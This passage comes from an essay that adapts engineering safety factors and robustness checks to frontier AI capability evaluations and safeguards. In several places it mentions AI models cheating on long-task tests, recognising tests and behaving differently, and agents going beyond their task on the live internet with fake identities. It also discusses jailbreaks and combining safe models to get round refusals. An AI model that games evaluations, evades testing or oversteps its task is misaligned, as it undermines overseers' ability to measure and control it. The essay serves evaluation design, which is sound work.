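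Within months, the distance became hard to measure. A test can locate a model's limit only if it includes enough tasks that the model fails, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

In June, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. If the danger threshold were 40 hours, the model would be below it by a factor of 3.5 under the first scoring rule and above it by a factor of more than 6.7 under the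 second.

In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR now recommends assessments that look at other evidence, namely a developer's internal incidents, whether its agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up the developer's own progress.

### A check with partial factors

The three items in the European code could each get a partial factor, as loads and strengths do in a building code. The example below uses invented numbers and covers the first two items, and safeguards come later.

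A model manages 10-hour tasks, and the attack in the reference scenario requires 40-hour tasks. The evaluator applies three factors:

- 1.5 for elicitation, because an attacker may get more out of the model than the testers did
- 2 for growth before the next review
- 1.5 for transfer to the field, because the test tasks may be harder for the model than the real ones

These factors multiply to 4.5, so the evaluator must treat the model as if it could manage 45-hour tasks, and the model fails. A developer could also divide 40 hours by 4.5 before running any test to find the longest time horizon at which a model would still pass, which is 8.9 hours.

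The factor for growth follows from a formula:

growth factor = 2^(time until the next review / doubling time)

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, so a factor of 2 is right if the next review is a little over four months away. With a review every three months, the factor falls to 1.6, and the model passes the whole check when counted as able to manage 36-hour tasks. The European code allows a company up to 12 months between reviews of its safety framework. A 12-month gap would raise the factor to 6.9, and the model would count as able to manage 156-hour tasks. A developer can therefore use a smaller margin by reviewing more often.

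This is the pace across a series of new models. A released model's weights stay the same, and only the tools and further training around it improve, so evaluators should base its growth factor on how quickly those improve. A verdict like METR's, which covers everything a developer may build before the next review, needs the faster rate for new models.

### Why the errors do not cancel out

An evaluator could object that multiplying the three factors assumes the worst about everything at once, which a building code avoids doing with snow and wind. If the errors are independent and each could go either way, they will partly cancel. The usual method is to take the logarithm of each factor, square it, add up the squares, take the square root and convert back:

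√(0.41² + 0.69² + 0.41²) = 0.90, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.5

Changing the method has changed the verdict on the same evidence. The model now counts as able to manage 25-hour tasks and passes comfortably.

The smaller figure isn't justified here. Testers often miss some of a model's ability, but apart from luck, cheating or leaked answers, they can't elicit ability it doesn't have. The factor of 2 for growth is the best estimate of what will happen rather than an error, and averaging it away would assume that AI is as likely to get worse by the next review as to get better. Only transfer can go in either direction, since a written test may overstate or understate what a person can do with the model. No other factor can offset it, so the total is again 4.5.

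A developer could better reply that the factor of 1.5 for elicitation may be pessimistic and the typical shortfall may be only 1.25. In that case, the evaluator should multiply by 1.25 in full and treat the remaining 1.2 as scatter, which can be combined with the scatter in transfer. The total is then 3.9, and the model passes at 39 hours. The margin may also count some improvements twice. If someone invents a better agent tool next month, it counts as growth but also shows that this month's elicitation was weak.

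The example leaves out measurement error. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the upper end of METR's confidence interval was 5 hours and 50 minutes, about 2.2 times the central estimate. The central estimate could be too high or too low, so combining this error with transfer is legitimate.

| How the evaluator combines the factors | Total factor | Model counts as managing | Verdict at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
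| Multiplies all three | 4.5 | 45-hour tasks | Fails |
| Treats all three as independent errors | 2.5 | 25-hour tasks | Passes |
| Splits elicitation into a typical shortfall and scatter | 3.9 | 39-hour tasks | Passes |
| Multiplies elicitation and growth, combines transfer with measurement error | 7.3 | 73-hour tasks | Fails |

A standard would have to prescribe the method along with the factors. Otherwise a developer could choose whichever row let the model through.

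### Where the factors could come from

Past errors are the most direct evidence for how large the margin should be. Under the European code, the margin should reflect the historical accuracy of similar assessments. To measure past errors in elicitation, a developer could retest its older models every year with the best current tools and record how far each result exceeds the one at release. If 19 of 20 models had improved by less than a factor of 3, a safety margin of a factor of 3 would be defensible, at least for similar models.

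Forecasts provide a similar record for growth. *Think Fast*, a study with data up to April 2026, estimated the length of tasks that models can do without writing out their reasoning. Its median forecast was that this time horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's time horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. A growth factor taken from the earlier forecast would have been too small within half a year.

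Trials could set the factor for transfer by comparing a model's test results with what people achieve using it, but they would have to be much larger than those run so far. Even with results from all its tasks pooled, the laboratory trial with 153 novices was consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about a quarter to AI multiplying it by 2.6. That range is too wide to distinguish a factor of 1.5 from no effect.

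Where data are missing, Touzet and colleagues recommend structured expert elicitation, in which researchers ask experts for estimates using a fixed procedure and check how well calibrated the experts are. The check matters because forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices in the laboratory trial would succeed.

Toxicologists have long set safety margins by convention. To find a safe daily dose of a chemical for people, they traditionally take the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals and divide it by 100. One factor of ten allows for people being more sensitive than animals, and the other for some people being more sensitive than others. If that dose is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight in rats, the limit for people is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram. Toxicologists can replace these default factors for a particular chemical once they have measured how animals and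 people process it.

AI evaluators could copy this arrangement by setting a large default margin that developers may lower by producing data. Developers would then have a reason to run the retests and trials that nobody has to run now. However, there is no evidence that AI tests need the same margin as animal studies. Toxicologists can raise the dose until the animals fall ill, so they start from a harm they have observed. In the example, applying two factors of ten would fail any model that could manage tasks longer than 24 minutes.

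### What probability of catastrophe to tolerate

Engineers could calculate their safety factors because they had first chosen a target for the reliability index. AI has no such target. In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, published by the research institute MIRI, a former ExxonMobil engineer knew of no major AI company that had disclosed a concrete estimate of the risk remaining after its precautions.

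Other industries have written down how much risk they tolerate. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) collect examples from aviation and nuclear power in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, and Zamalloa-Chion (2025) lists many more in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk*.

| Event | Highest tolerated probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Failure that prevents an American aircraft from flying and landing safely | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | Koessler and colleagues |
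| Death of a member of the public from a British nuclear plant | 1 in 10,000 per year, and below 1 in a million to be "broadly acceptable" | Koessler and colleagues |
| Sudden, widespread failure of an ordinary American building | About 1 in 1.4 million per year | Zamalloa-Chion |
| The same for an American hospital | 1 in 10 million per year | Zamalloa-Chion |
| One death from a single hazard at a well-run refinery | Very roughly 1 in 10,000 per year | MIRI |
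| Loss of the crew on a NASA mission | 1 in 270 per mission | MIRI |

The astronauts know and accept the risk, unlike people who live near a nuclear plant or an AI company's customers. The acceptable probability of an accident also falls as the number of people it could kill rises. If society tolerates a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of one death, then to keep expected deaths the same, it should tolerate only a 1 in 100 million annual chance of an accident that kills 10,000.

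For AI, *Responsible Scaling*, from the policy institute IAPS, tentatively proposed annual risk limits in 2024. A company would choose a threshold between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 billion for the upper of two safety levels in Anthropic's scheme at the time, and the threshold for the lower level would be a hundred times smaller. These figures apply to the risk before any safeguards. The range for the upper level spans a factor of a million, so the proposal leaves most of the decision open.

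An evaluator with a target for acceptable risk could calculate the safety factor instead of inventing it. Suppose a regulator tolerates a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that a model leads to a catastrophe. Suppose also that, if the model has the dangerous ability, there is a 1 in 100 chance that somebody uses it successfully within a year. The regulator can then accept a 1 in 1,000 chance that the evaluation has wrongly passed such a model.

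If the error in transfer follows a lognormal curve and exceeds a factor of 1.5 one time in 20, it exceeds a factor of about 2.1 one time in 1,000. With that larger factor and the other two unchanged, the model counts as able to manage 64-hour tasks. If somebody were certain to misuse a dangerous model, the acceptable error rate for the evaluation would be one in 100,000, which would raise the factor to 2.9 and the result to 86 hours.

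Each step of this calculation depends on a number that nobody has measured, and the far end of the curve matters most, as it does for buildings. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise against deciding whether to release a model based on such estimates alone. They recommend that companies define a tolerable risk, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on those thresholds, which are easier to test. American nuclear regulators already use tolerable risks in a similarly indirect way, to determine which safety measures are adequate.

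Somebody also has to decide how to weigh a model's benefits against its dangers, how much safety should cost, and what to do when both are uncertain. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limit. Companies have an incentive to set a generous limit, just as they have an incentive to choose an easy scenario.

### False precision and shaky scales

In the worked example, a model failed at 45 hours against a limit of 40. It would have passed at 39 hours if the factor for transfer had been 1.3 instead of 1.5, and nobody knows that factor to within 0.2. Errors in the underlying measurement can change the result by as much. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% reduction would bring the 45 hours down to 36, which is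 also below the limit.

Numbers like these can also give a false impression of safety. Zamalloa-Chion doesn't want AI companies to make clever arguments that the chance of disaster is 1 in 10 billion, or regulators to ask for such arguments. Koessler and colleagues warn that a limit on estimated risk rewards people for producing low estimates.

These are good reasons not to treat 39 hours as safe and 41 as dangerous, and an evaluator could instead test further whenever a result is near the limit. But they are weaker reasons for using no factors at all. A developer who calls a model "sufficiently far away" from a threshold is also making assumptions about elicitation, growth and transfer, without stating them. If the developer writes down a factor of 1.5 for elicitation, others can at least retest the model and show if the factor should have been 3.

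The objection about scales is harder to answer. Multiplying kilograms makes sense, but many AI tests produce percentages, and multiplying a score of 60% by 4.5 gives an impossible 270%. An evaluator could convert the score to odds first, which turns 60% into 87%, but nobody knows what an attacker could do with a model that scores 87%. Touzet and colleagues describe capability scores as inputs to a model of risk, not its output.

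Hours of human work are a better scale because they can at least be multiplied. But a 40-hour task may not be four times as hard as a 10-hour one, and a model's performance on programming tasks may be a poor predictor of its performance on laboratory tasks of the same length. A model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, also depends on the success rate the evaluator picks. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes at a 50% success rate but only about 30 minutes at 80%. An attacker who can easily retry might need only a 10% success rate, at which the time horizon would be longer.

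Evaluators can avoid some of the difficulty of setting a margin by building it into the tasks instead of the score. They would choose tasks clearly easier than those the attack requires, and approve the model only if it fails them. Experts would still have to judge how much easier the tasks are, but they can examine the tasks to do so.

### When a model reaches the alarm level

A margin protects people only if the developer acts when a model enters it. Anthropic's first policy required a pause if stronger protections were not ready. It also let the company investigate whether the test that gave the warning had been too cautious and, if so, write a new one. This exception is reasonable because a test designed to warn early will sometimes give false alarms, but it lets the company decide whether a warning about its own model was false.

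In a discussion titled *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critic complained that Anthropic had set a threshold in its policy and later, in the test results for Claude 3 Opus, called it only a "yellow line", an early warning below the real limit. The reply was that the two sides were using different terms for the same thing. If so, the policy had not made clear to an attentive reader where the safety margin began.

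The other case involves OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which scored 76%, 80% and seven out of eight on three cybersecurity tests. The commentary *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max* argues that such scores should either trigger the next level of concern or lead to harder tests. OpenAI's safety advisers recommended harder tests and concluded that the model had not yet reached High. They may have been right about the model, but if a developer can respond to every high score with a harder test, the safety margin never constrains the developer.

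A standard could require a developer whose model fails the check to put the stronger safeguards in place first, and only then try to show, with a harder test, that they were unnecessary. A false alarm would cost the developer some money and cause some delay, which would encourage developers to have the harder test ready.

### Margins on safeguards

Once a model has a dangerous ability, there is no longer a gap between what it can do and what would be dangerous, so the safety margin has to come from the safeguards. OpenAI has been in this position with cyberattacks since it rated Astra Critical.

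Developers mostly describe the strength of safeguards by comparing them with earlier ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the company has tightened its internal isolation and monitoring. Anthropic promises filters at least as robust as its first-generation Constitutional Classifiers for models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. Such comparisons keep safeguards from getting weaker, but they don't show how much effort an attacker would need. A filter that stays equally strong also protects less as attackers improve.

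Evaluators can also run a partial-factor check on safeguards, using the limit state T = W + E from the safety case by Clymer and colleagues. Suppose, with invented figures, that the most persistent attackers worth planning for give up after 80 days (T), the attack takes 30 days (W), and a red team needed 90 days to get past the safeguards (E). An attacker then needs 120 days, which is more than 80, so the safeguards hold. Because E is a resistance, it is divided by the partial factors. Dividing by 1.5 for attackers who are better than the red team, and by 2 for new methods that appear before the next review, reduces E to 30 days. The attacker now needs only 60 days, which is less than 80, so the safeguards fail the check.

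Anthropic wants its red team to become better at finding jailbreaks than the combined participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay people for reporting jailbreaks. If it succeeds, the time its red team needs will be closer to the time the best attackers need, which would support a smaller factor for skilled attackers.

No divisor covers a published jailbreak, because E then drops to almost nothing for everyone at once. The useful margin in this case is on response time. In 2023, Anthropic committed to fixing such a flaw promptly, for example within half the time in which catastrophic harm could realistically occur, which is a safety factor of 2. With the three months in Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer would have about six weeks to fix the flaw, but it would have only two days if an attack took four days.

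A developer that has published a model's weights can't use either kind of margin. For an open-weight model, the whole margin has to be the gap between the model's ability and the dangerous level on the day of release, and the growth factor has to cover as many years as people are likely to keep using the model.

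## What can be done about combinations nobody has listed?

A safety margin helps when a listed load is heavier than expected, or when a model is more capable than its test results suggested. It may do nothing in a situation nobody listed. The designers of the Citicorp tower in New York checked the wind on each side, but not on two sides at once. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge allowed for the wind's steady push but overlooked that it could twist the deck. At Ronan Point, a block of flats in London, a gas explosion in one flat brought down a whole corner of the building.

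### Diagonal winds on the Citicorp tower

The 59-storey Citicorp tower, completed in 1977, stands on a central core and four legs. The legs are in the middle of its sides because a church occupied one corner of the site. V-shaped braces carry the wind load to the legs. According to NIST's *Blown Away*, New York's 1970 building code required engineers to check only winds that blow straight at a face.

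In 1978 the structural engineer, William LeMessurier, looked again at diagonal winds after a student called him. According to *City Perils*, he calculated that they would increase the strain in half of the braces by 40%. Welded joints could have withstood this, but he had recently learned that the builders had used bolts instead. Workers strengthened the joints at night. Hurricane Ella approached on 1 September, before they had finished, but turned away. The public didn't learn about the problem until 1995.

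The strengthening may have been unnecessary. In *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section*, Park, Duthinh and colleagues (2019) used pressures measured on a wind-tunnel model to calculate the forces in a very similar tower. Wind hitting a face put up to 104 meganewtons of force on a leg, compared with 74 for diagonal wind. Diagonal wind also strained the braces about a quarter less. The model stood alone in open terrain, but in *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads*, Duthinh later examined results from the original wind-tunnel tests, which had included the neighbouring buildings, and found that wind hitting a face still had a stronger tipping effect on the tower.

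Duthinh thinks that LeMessurier treated a diagonal wind as two face winds, both at full strength at the same moment, which doubles the force in some braces. In reality the wind fluctuates and the two peaks don't coincide. The 2017 edition of the American load standard counts 75% of each, so a brace that both winds load equally must carry 1.5 times the force of one face wind. (The 40% may come from geometry. A diagonal wind of the same total force pushes with 71% of it along each axis of the building, and twice 71% is 141%.)

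So the size of the danger depended almost entirely on an assumption about how two known loads combine. One phone call exposed the gap in the list, but it took forty years and much better measurements to find out whether the gap mattered. The tower was soon strengthened, but the building code did not improve right away. Engineers Ireland finds it curious that LeMessurier did not try to change New York's rules at the time.

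### Wind-driven twisting at Tacoma Narrows

On 7 November 1940, in winds of about 42 miles per hour, the deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State began to twist by up to 45 degrees each way. About an hour later, most of the main span fell into the water. According to STRUCTURE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*, a federal board of engineers concluded that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces, including wind, that designers usually considered.

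A static calculation treats the wind as a steady push. But the Tacoma Narrows Bridge's deck was only 8 feet deep, and its main span was 72 times as long as the deck was wide, so it twisted easily. The Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* gives torsional flutter as the main explanation for the collapse. In this kind of flutter, a small twist changes the flow of air around the deck, the changed flow twists the deck further, and the movement builds until something breaks.

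Textbooks long blamed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse on resonance, the effect that makes a swing go higher when someone pushes it in time with its own rhythm. *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse* (Olson, Wolf and Hook, 2015) explains why later authors rejected this. Resonance would have been strongest near one wind speed, but the twisting at Tacoma grew stronger as the wind rose. Experts still disagree about some of the details.

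A larger safety factor on the wind load would have helped the Tacoma Narrows Bridge only by accident, because the calculation had no term for forces created by the deck's own motion. The mechanism wasn't new. Light, flexible suspension bridges had failed in the wind throughout the nineteenth century, the last major one in 1889. Four months after the collapse, J. K. Finch, a professor of civil engineering, reviewed that record and concluded that engineers had forgotten it.

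Bridge engineers around the world then re-examined other suspension bridges. According to ASCE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridges*, an American advisory board studied the effects of wind from 1942 to 1954. The United States now requires wind-tunnel tests on a model of every bridge built with federal money. These tests can reveal problems that a longer list of load cases might miss, because a model in a wind tunnel may twist even if its designer never considered twisting.

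### The gas explosion at Ronan Point

On 16 May 1968, gas exploded on the 18th floor of Ronan Point, a 22-storey tower that was barely two months old. London Museum's *Built to fail* calls the blast relatively minor, but the corner of the tower collapsed and five people died. According to Building's *What went wrong and why*, the gas had leaked through a faulty nut on a cooker's supply hose, and a tenant's match set it off. The official inquiry found that most engineers who worked on tall blocks of this type had not considered progressive collapse, in which the failure of one part brings down the next.

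The government's new regulations did more than add gas explosions to the list of loads. They applied to all new buildings of five storeys or more and guarded against progressive collapse "whether caused by explosions or otherwise", a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1970). Structural engineers had worried about a narrower rule. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Institution's comments to the Ministry of Housing and Local Government* (1969) criticised the draft for taking the evidence on gas explosions too literally.

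### Planning for damage from any cause

European engineers now use a developed version of this idea. CEN's *Eurocode 1* (2006), from the European standards body, covers accidents that a designer can identify, such as a lorry hitting a column, and also local failures "from an unspecified cause". For unspecified causes, what the designer has to do depends mainly on a building's size and use:

- Houses of up to four storeys need only meet the ordinary rules.
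- Offices and flats of up to four storeys also need horizontal ties, which hold the floors, columns and walls together.
- Offices and flats of 5 to 15 storeys need vertical ties as well, or must pass a check in which the designer removes columns on paper.
- Taller blocks, and stadiums for more than 5,000 spectators, need a risk assessment that considers unforeseeable hazards as well as foreseeable ones.

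If a column gives way, ties can help the floor above it hang from the parts around it. The required strength of a tie depends on the floor, not the accident. In CEN's example, a department store floor weighs 3 kilonewtons (kN) per square metre and can hold another 5 kN per square metre of people and goods. The designer counts the floor's full weight and half of the additional load, which gives 5.5 kN per square metre. For a tie that spans 6 metres and serves a strip 2.5 metres wide, the formula gives 0.8 × 5.5 × 2.5 × 6 = 66 kN. The designer uses 75 kN because that is the minimum for such a tie.

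For the removal check, the designer deletes one column from the calculation and works out whether the building would still stand. The damage may cover no more than 15% of the floor area or 100 square metres, whichever is less, on each of two adjacent storeys. On a floor of 500 square metres, the limit is therefore 75 square metres. The designer then puts the column back and removes the next one.

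A column or wall whose loss would do more damage than this counts as a key element and has to withstand a load of 34 kN per square metre. On a wall panel 3 metres high and 4 metres wide, that is 408 kN, or about the weight of 42 tonnes.

The designer doesn't have to say what destroyed the column, whether it was a gas explosion, a lorry or a builder's mistake. Removing one column at a time also keeps the work manageable. A ten-storey building with 20 columns on each storey needs 200 checks, whereas checking every pair would take 19,900.

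JCSS's *Annex A* explains that engineers accept some damage because making a structure strong enough to resist every accidental load is usually extremely expensive, so it can be better to let a few parts fail and limit the total damage.

The rules do not specifically deal with terrorism, although CEN notes that a building designed to keep damage local may be robust enough against that too. Engineers are still debating the rules. In *Support to the implementation, harmonization and further development of the Eurocodes*, Andre, Anghileri and colleagues (2024) discuss weaknesses in the current rules and propose more detailed ones.

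In the second generation of the Eurocodes, the European standards for structural design, robustness means withstanding "unforeseen adverse events" without disproportionate damage, but most structures that follow the ordinary rules are assumed to be robust enough already (Formichi, *The Second Generation Eurocodes*, 2025). BSI's *Eurocode 1* (2025) moves the strategies for robustness into the general part of the code.

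### Safe models that are harmful together

Evaluators who test one AI model at a time can miss what an adversary could do by combining models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found that combining two models succeeded at much higher rates than using either model alone on all four tasks they tested: writing code with security flaws, making explicit images, writing hacking scripts and composing manipulative tweets.

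Combining models can be dangerous because each can do a different part of a harmful task. A strong model that refuses harmful requests will still help with the parts that are difficult but look innocent, while a weaker model with poor safeguards can handle the parts that are malicious but easy. The strong model then contributes to the harm without giving a harmful answer, so a red team that counts harmful answers would find nothing wrong with it.

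These tasks are much less severe than the harms that capability thresholds are meant to prevent. The division of labour also fails if one step is both difficult and plainly malicious, because the weak model can't do it and the strong one refuses. Such failures become less likely as weakly protected models improve, because those models can do more of the difficult steps.

Evaluators who test a helpful-only model already cover part of the problem. That model will also carry out the malicious steps, so if it is better than the weaker model at everything, adding the weaker one helps the attacker little. The result from Jones and colleagues therefore weakens arguments that safeguards will prevent misuse more than it weakens arguments that a model isn't capable enough.

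But capability tests can also miss a combination if the models have different strengths. Suppose an attack has two steps. One model succeeds at the first step 80% of the time and at the second 10% of the time, and another model has these rates reversed. Each model alone would complete the attack in 8% of attempts, but an attacker who used the better model for each step would complete it in 64%. If the limit is 15%, both models pass when tested separately, even though their combined success rate is more than four times the limit.

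Agents can also combine their efforts without anyone planning it. In AISI's cyber tests, later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so runs that the evaluators had set up separately were no longer independent. An evaluator who looked at each run by itself could have missed this, much as a static calculation missed the twisting at Tacoma.

### Too many combinations to test

Suppose an evaluator lists ten factors that could make an attack easier, such as a second model, internet access, a published jailbreak, stolen passwords or an accomplice. These form 45 pairs and 1,023 possible sets of one or more. At one test a week, the pairs would take most of a year and all the sets nearly 20 years. An eleventh factor would roughly double the number of sets, to 2,047.

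Testing several factors at once covers many combinations in few tests. With ten factors, five tests of six factors each can cover every pair at least once, along with 90 of the 120 groups of three. This works if each factor is assigned to a different set of three tests, since there are exactly ten such sets and any two of them share a test. If every factor only ever made an attack easier, a single test with all ten would be the worst case.

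One factor can reduce the effect of another. In the hospital example from an earlier section, tools bought from criminals made an attack by beginners more likely to succeed but reduced how much one of the models helped. A failed test with six factors also gives little evidence about any particular pair, because the testers may never have used those two together. Even a clever design covers only the ten factors that somebody listed.

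### Why an attacker's peaks coincide

Building codes limit the number of load combinations by assuming that only one load is extreme at a time. This is reasonable when the loads are independent, because two peaks that each occur on one day in a thousand will then coincide on one day in a million. The table shows how quickly such coincidences become more common if the loads are connected.

| How the two peaks are related | How often they coincide |
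|---|---|
| They are independent | Once in 1,000,000 days, or about 2,700 years |
| They share a cause, and the second comes on one in ten of the first's days | Once in 10,000 days, or about 27 years |
| An attacker waits for the first and causes the second | Once in 1,000 days, or less than 3 years |
| An attacker can cause both | Whenever the attacker chooses |

For example, a hacker who discovers a flaw in a hospital's software can keep it secret until somebody publishes a new jailbreak. The two may rarely be available at the same time, but the hacker will attack when they are.

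Under the Eurocode, engineers may treat loads with strongly correlated effects as one load, which Formichi calls the single-source principle. They typically apply it to a structure's own weight, but an attacker who coordinates several methods is also a single source. Adding those methods together at full strength would often be right, although adding two winds that way was probably a mistake at the Citicorp tower, because gusts are not coordinated.

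Evaluators don't have to assume everything at once. Each ingredient of an attack takes money, time or skill, and a plan with more steps has more ways to go wrong. An evaluator could therefore replace the code's reduced companion values with the budget of the attacker in the reference scenario. Any combination within that budget would count at full strength, and the evaluator would ignore the rest. The two helpdesk workers with $20,000 could pay for a second model and some tools, but probably not for a team of experienced intruders.

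### Testing without a list

An evaluator can also look for dangerous combinations without naming them first. Measure 3.2 of the European code of practice requires companies that sign it to include open-ended testing, in which testers explore what a model can do instead of scoring it on fixed tasks. The aim is to find unexpected behaviours, the limits of the model's capabilities and emergent properties. This can reveal a mechanism that nobody had thought of.

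Open-ended testing is much better at finding problems than at ruling them out. If a dangerous combination turns up in one exploratory session out of 200 on average, then 100 independent sessions have a 61% chance of missing it. Open-ended testing also has no natural end or pass mark, so two companies could put in very different amounts of effort and both report finding nothing.

The choice of testers also matters, because people who built a system tend to share the assumptions behind it. At Citicorp, the engineer rechecked the design only after a student prompted him to. It would be sensible for any open-ended test to include outsiders with different backgrounds, such as people who know hospitals or laboratories better than they know AI. The evaluator can then turn whatever they find into a fixed scenario and routinely test later models on it.

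### Searching for hazards systematically

Engineers in other industries have methods for finding dangerous combinations on paper, and Touzet and colleagues show how evaluators could adapt them to AI. In a fault tree, the analyst starts with the harm and works backwards, identifying at each step which events would have to occur together. An event tree runs forwards from a first event, such as a leaked password. In failure mode and effects analysis, the analyst goes through a system part by part, considering how each could fail and what would follow. Analysts use system-theoretic process analysis to look for harmful interactions, including those in which every part works as intended.

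Fault trees are particularly useful for combinations, because an analyst can use them to find the smallest sets of events that are enough to cause the harm. Most of the 1,023 sets in the example would not cause the harm, and the tree would show which few are worth testing.

The probabilities are less trustworthy than the tree. Touzet and colleagues criticise published estimates of AI risk because they tend to overlook how events depend on each other. Suppose three safeguards each stop 90% of harmful requests. If they work independently, one request in 1,000 gets past all three. If two of them are filters that miss exactly the same requests, one in 100 gets past. An attacker who finds a kind of request that all three miss will get through every time.

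A systematic search is also limited by what the people doing it can imagine. The best bridge designers of the 1930s would probably have left twisting out of a fault tree, since they did not think wind was particularly important. They could have found it in the record of nineteenth-century bridge failures. This is an argument for collecting AI incidents and near misses and starting each search with them.

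### Removing one safeguard on paper

A check much like the Eurocode's removal check could work for AI. An evaluator would assume that one safeguard has failed completely, for whatever reason, and ask what still limits the harm. Nuclear regulators similarly assume a single failure, but the test here would be whether the damage stays within a set limit.

Suppose attackers send a model 1,000 harmful requests a day (all numbers here are invented). Account checks stop half of them, filters stop 99% of the rest, and the model refuses 90% of what is left. With every safeguard working, attackers get one harmful answer every two days. The developer would need ten days to notice and repair a failed safeguard, and the standard allows no more than 100 harmful answers in that time.

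| Safeguard assumed to have failed | Harmful answers per day | Total after ten days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account checks | 1 | 10 | Passes |
| Refusals | 5 | 50 | Passes |
| Filters | 50 | 500 | Fails |
| Filters and refusals together | 500 | 5,000 | Fails |

The filters are this developer's key element. The developer could strengthen them, add another safeguard behind them, or notice failures sooner. With a response time of one day, only 50 harmful answers would get out, and the developer would pass the check on filters. Time also matters in CEN's rules, which require a damaged building to stand at least long enough for people to get out and rescuers to do their work.

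If one jailbreak can defeat both the filters and the refusals, they are a single obstacle to an attacker, and an evaluator should remove them together, as in the last row of the table. Otherwise a developer could pass the check by dividing one safeguard into several small ones and removing them one by one. CEN prevents this in buildings by specifying how much wall the designer has to remove. For a concrete wall, the length is up to 2.25 times the storey height, or 6.75 metres for a 3-metre storey. An AI standard would similarly need to define what counts as one safeguard.

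The same check can expose a weakness in models that have passed their capability tests. A developer may give such a model few safeguards because it seems unable to do serious harm. That inability is then the only barrier, and an evaluator can remove it on paper too, by assuming that the tests missed a dangerous capability. If nothing else would limit the harm, one mistaken evaluation could lead to a disaster. A regulator could ask for a few basic protections regardless of test results, such as activity logs and a way to withdraw access quickly, just as the Eurocode requires ties in a four-storey office block that has passed all its ordinary checks.

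Evaluators could also apply the check to their own work. Before AISI's tests in July 2026, someone could have assumed that the agents would go beyond their task and asked what would stop them on the live internet. Asking this would have shown how much depended on strangers being alert, without anyone having to predict fake identities or any other particular trick.

However, a limit is hard to set for harms that spread. A designer can limit the damage to 15% of a floor, but a single infection can start an epidemic. The limit would have to apply to an earlier step, such as the number of people who obtain working help with a weapon, and for the worst weapons it may have to be zero.

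Open-weight models are another difficult case because the evaluator has to remove the filters, account checks and refusals at once. If the remaining obstacles in the outside world would not keep the harm within the limit, the developer has no key element left to strengthen and would have to keep the weights private.

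## What happens when attackers, models or the technology change?

People with a stake in the results would read an AI standard and could respond to it, whereas publishing a snow load does not affect how much snow falls. Attackers could look for methods that no scenario covers, and developers could prepare a model to pass the scenarios without making it much safer. The model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Even if nobody reacted to the scenarios, AI might improve so quickly that a severe scenario became a mild one within a year.

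An engineer who designs a roof for the building code's snow load is preparing for a test, and the finished roof can carry that much snow. Preparing for a test becomes a problem when a company can improve its result without improving its protection, as some American banks did.

### How banks prepared for a recession on paper

Every year, the US Federal Reserve tests whether large banks have enough capital to absorb their losses and keep lending through a severe recession. It writes a scenario with figures for unemployment, house prices and other conditions, then uses economic models to estimate each bank's losses. Since 2020, these estimates have helped determine how much capital a bank must hold, so a better result saves the bank money.

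*Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025), a speech by a Federal Reserve governor, describes how some banks exploited stress tests. In the late 2010s they bought "macro hedges", many of which would pay out in a deep recession much like the one in the test. The hedges were cheap because investors thought such a recession extremely unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But the contracts were short-term, and in a real downturn the banks would have had to renew them at prohibitive prices. Supervisors eventually stopped the practice.

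An AI developer could do something similar with the hospital scenario from earlier sections, by training a filter that catches beginners who ask about hospital networks but misses the same questions about a school's network.

### Should the examiner publish the exam?

The banks managed this knowing only the scenarios and a general description of the Federal Reserve's models. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve proposed to publish the models in full and to take public comments on each year's scenarios before using them. It adopted the changes in September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

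Bowman (2025), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, gives the main arguments for publishing the stress test models in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*. Banks can't plan properly if they don't know how the Federal Reserve calculates their capital requirements, and outsiders who can read the models may find mistakes. Bowman also sees publication as a matter of due process. Waller (2025), in a statement of the same title, argues that the public should be able to see how the Federal Reserve calculates the stress test results because they help set capital requirements.

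Bank associations also sued in December 2024, and Bowman regrets that the Federal Reserve acted only once a lawsuit had become inevitable. An AI regulator that used a secret scenario to block a model worth billions of dollars could expect to be sued too.

Barr cast the only vote against. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, lists ten objections, several of which would apply to AI:

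- Banks can move money into assets whose risks the published models underestimate.
- Banks will object to whatever raises their requirements and keep quiet about whatever is too lenient, so the test will get easier over time.
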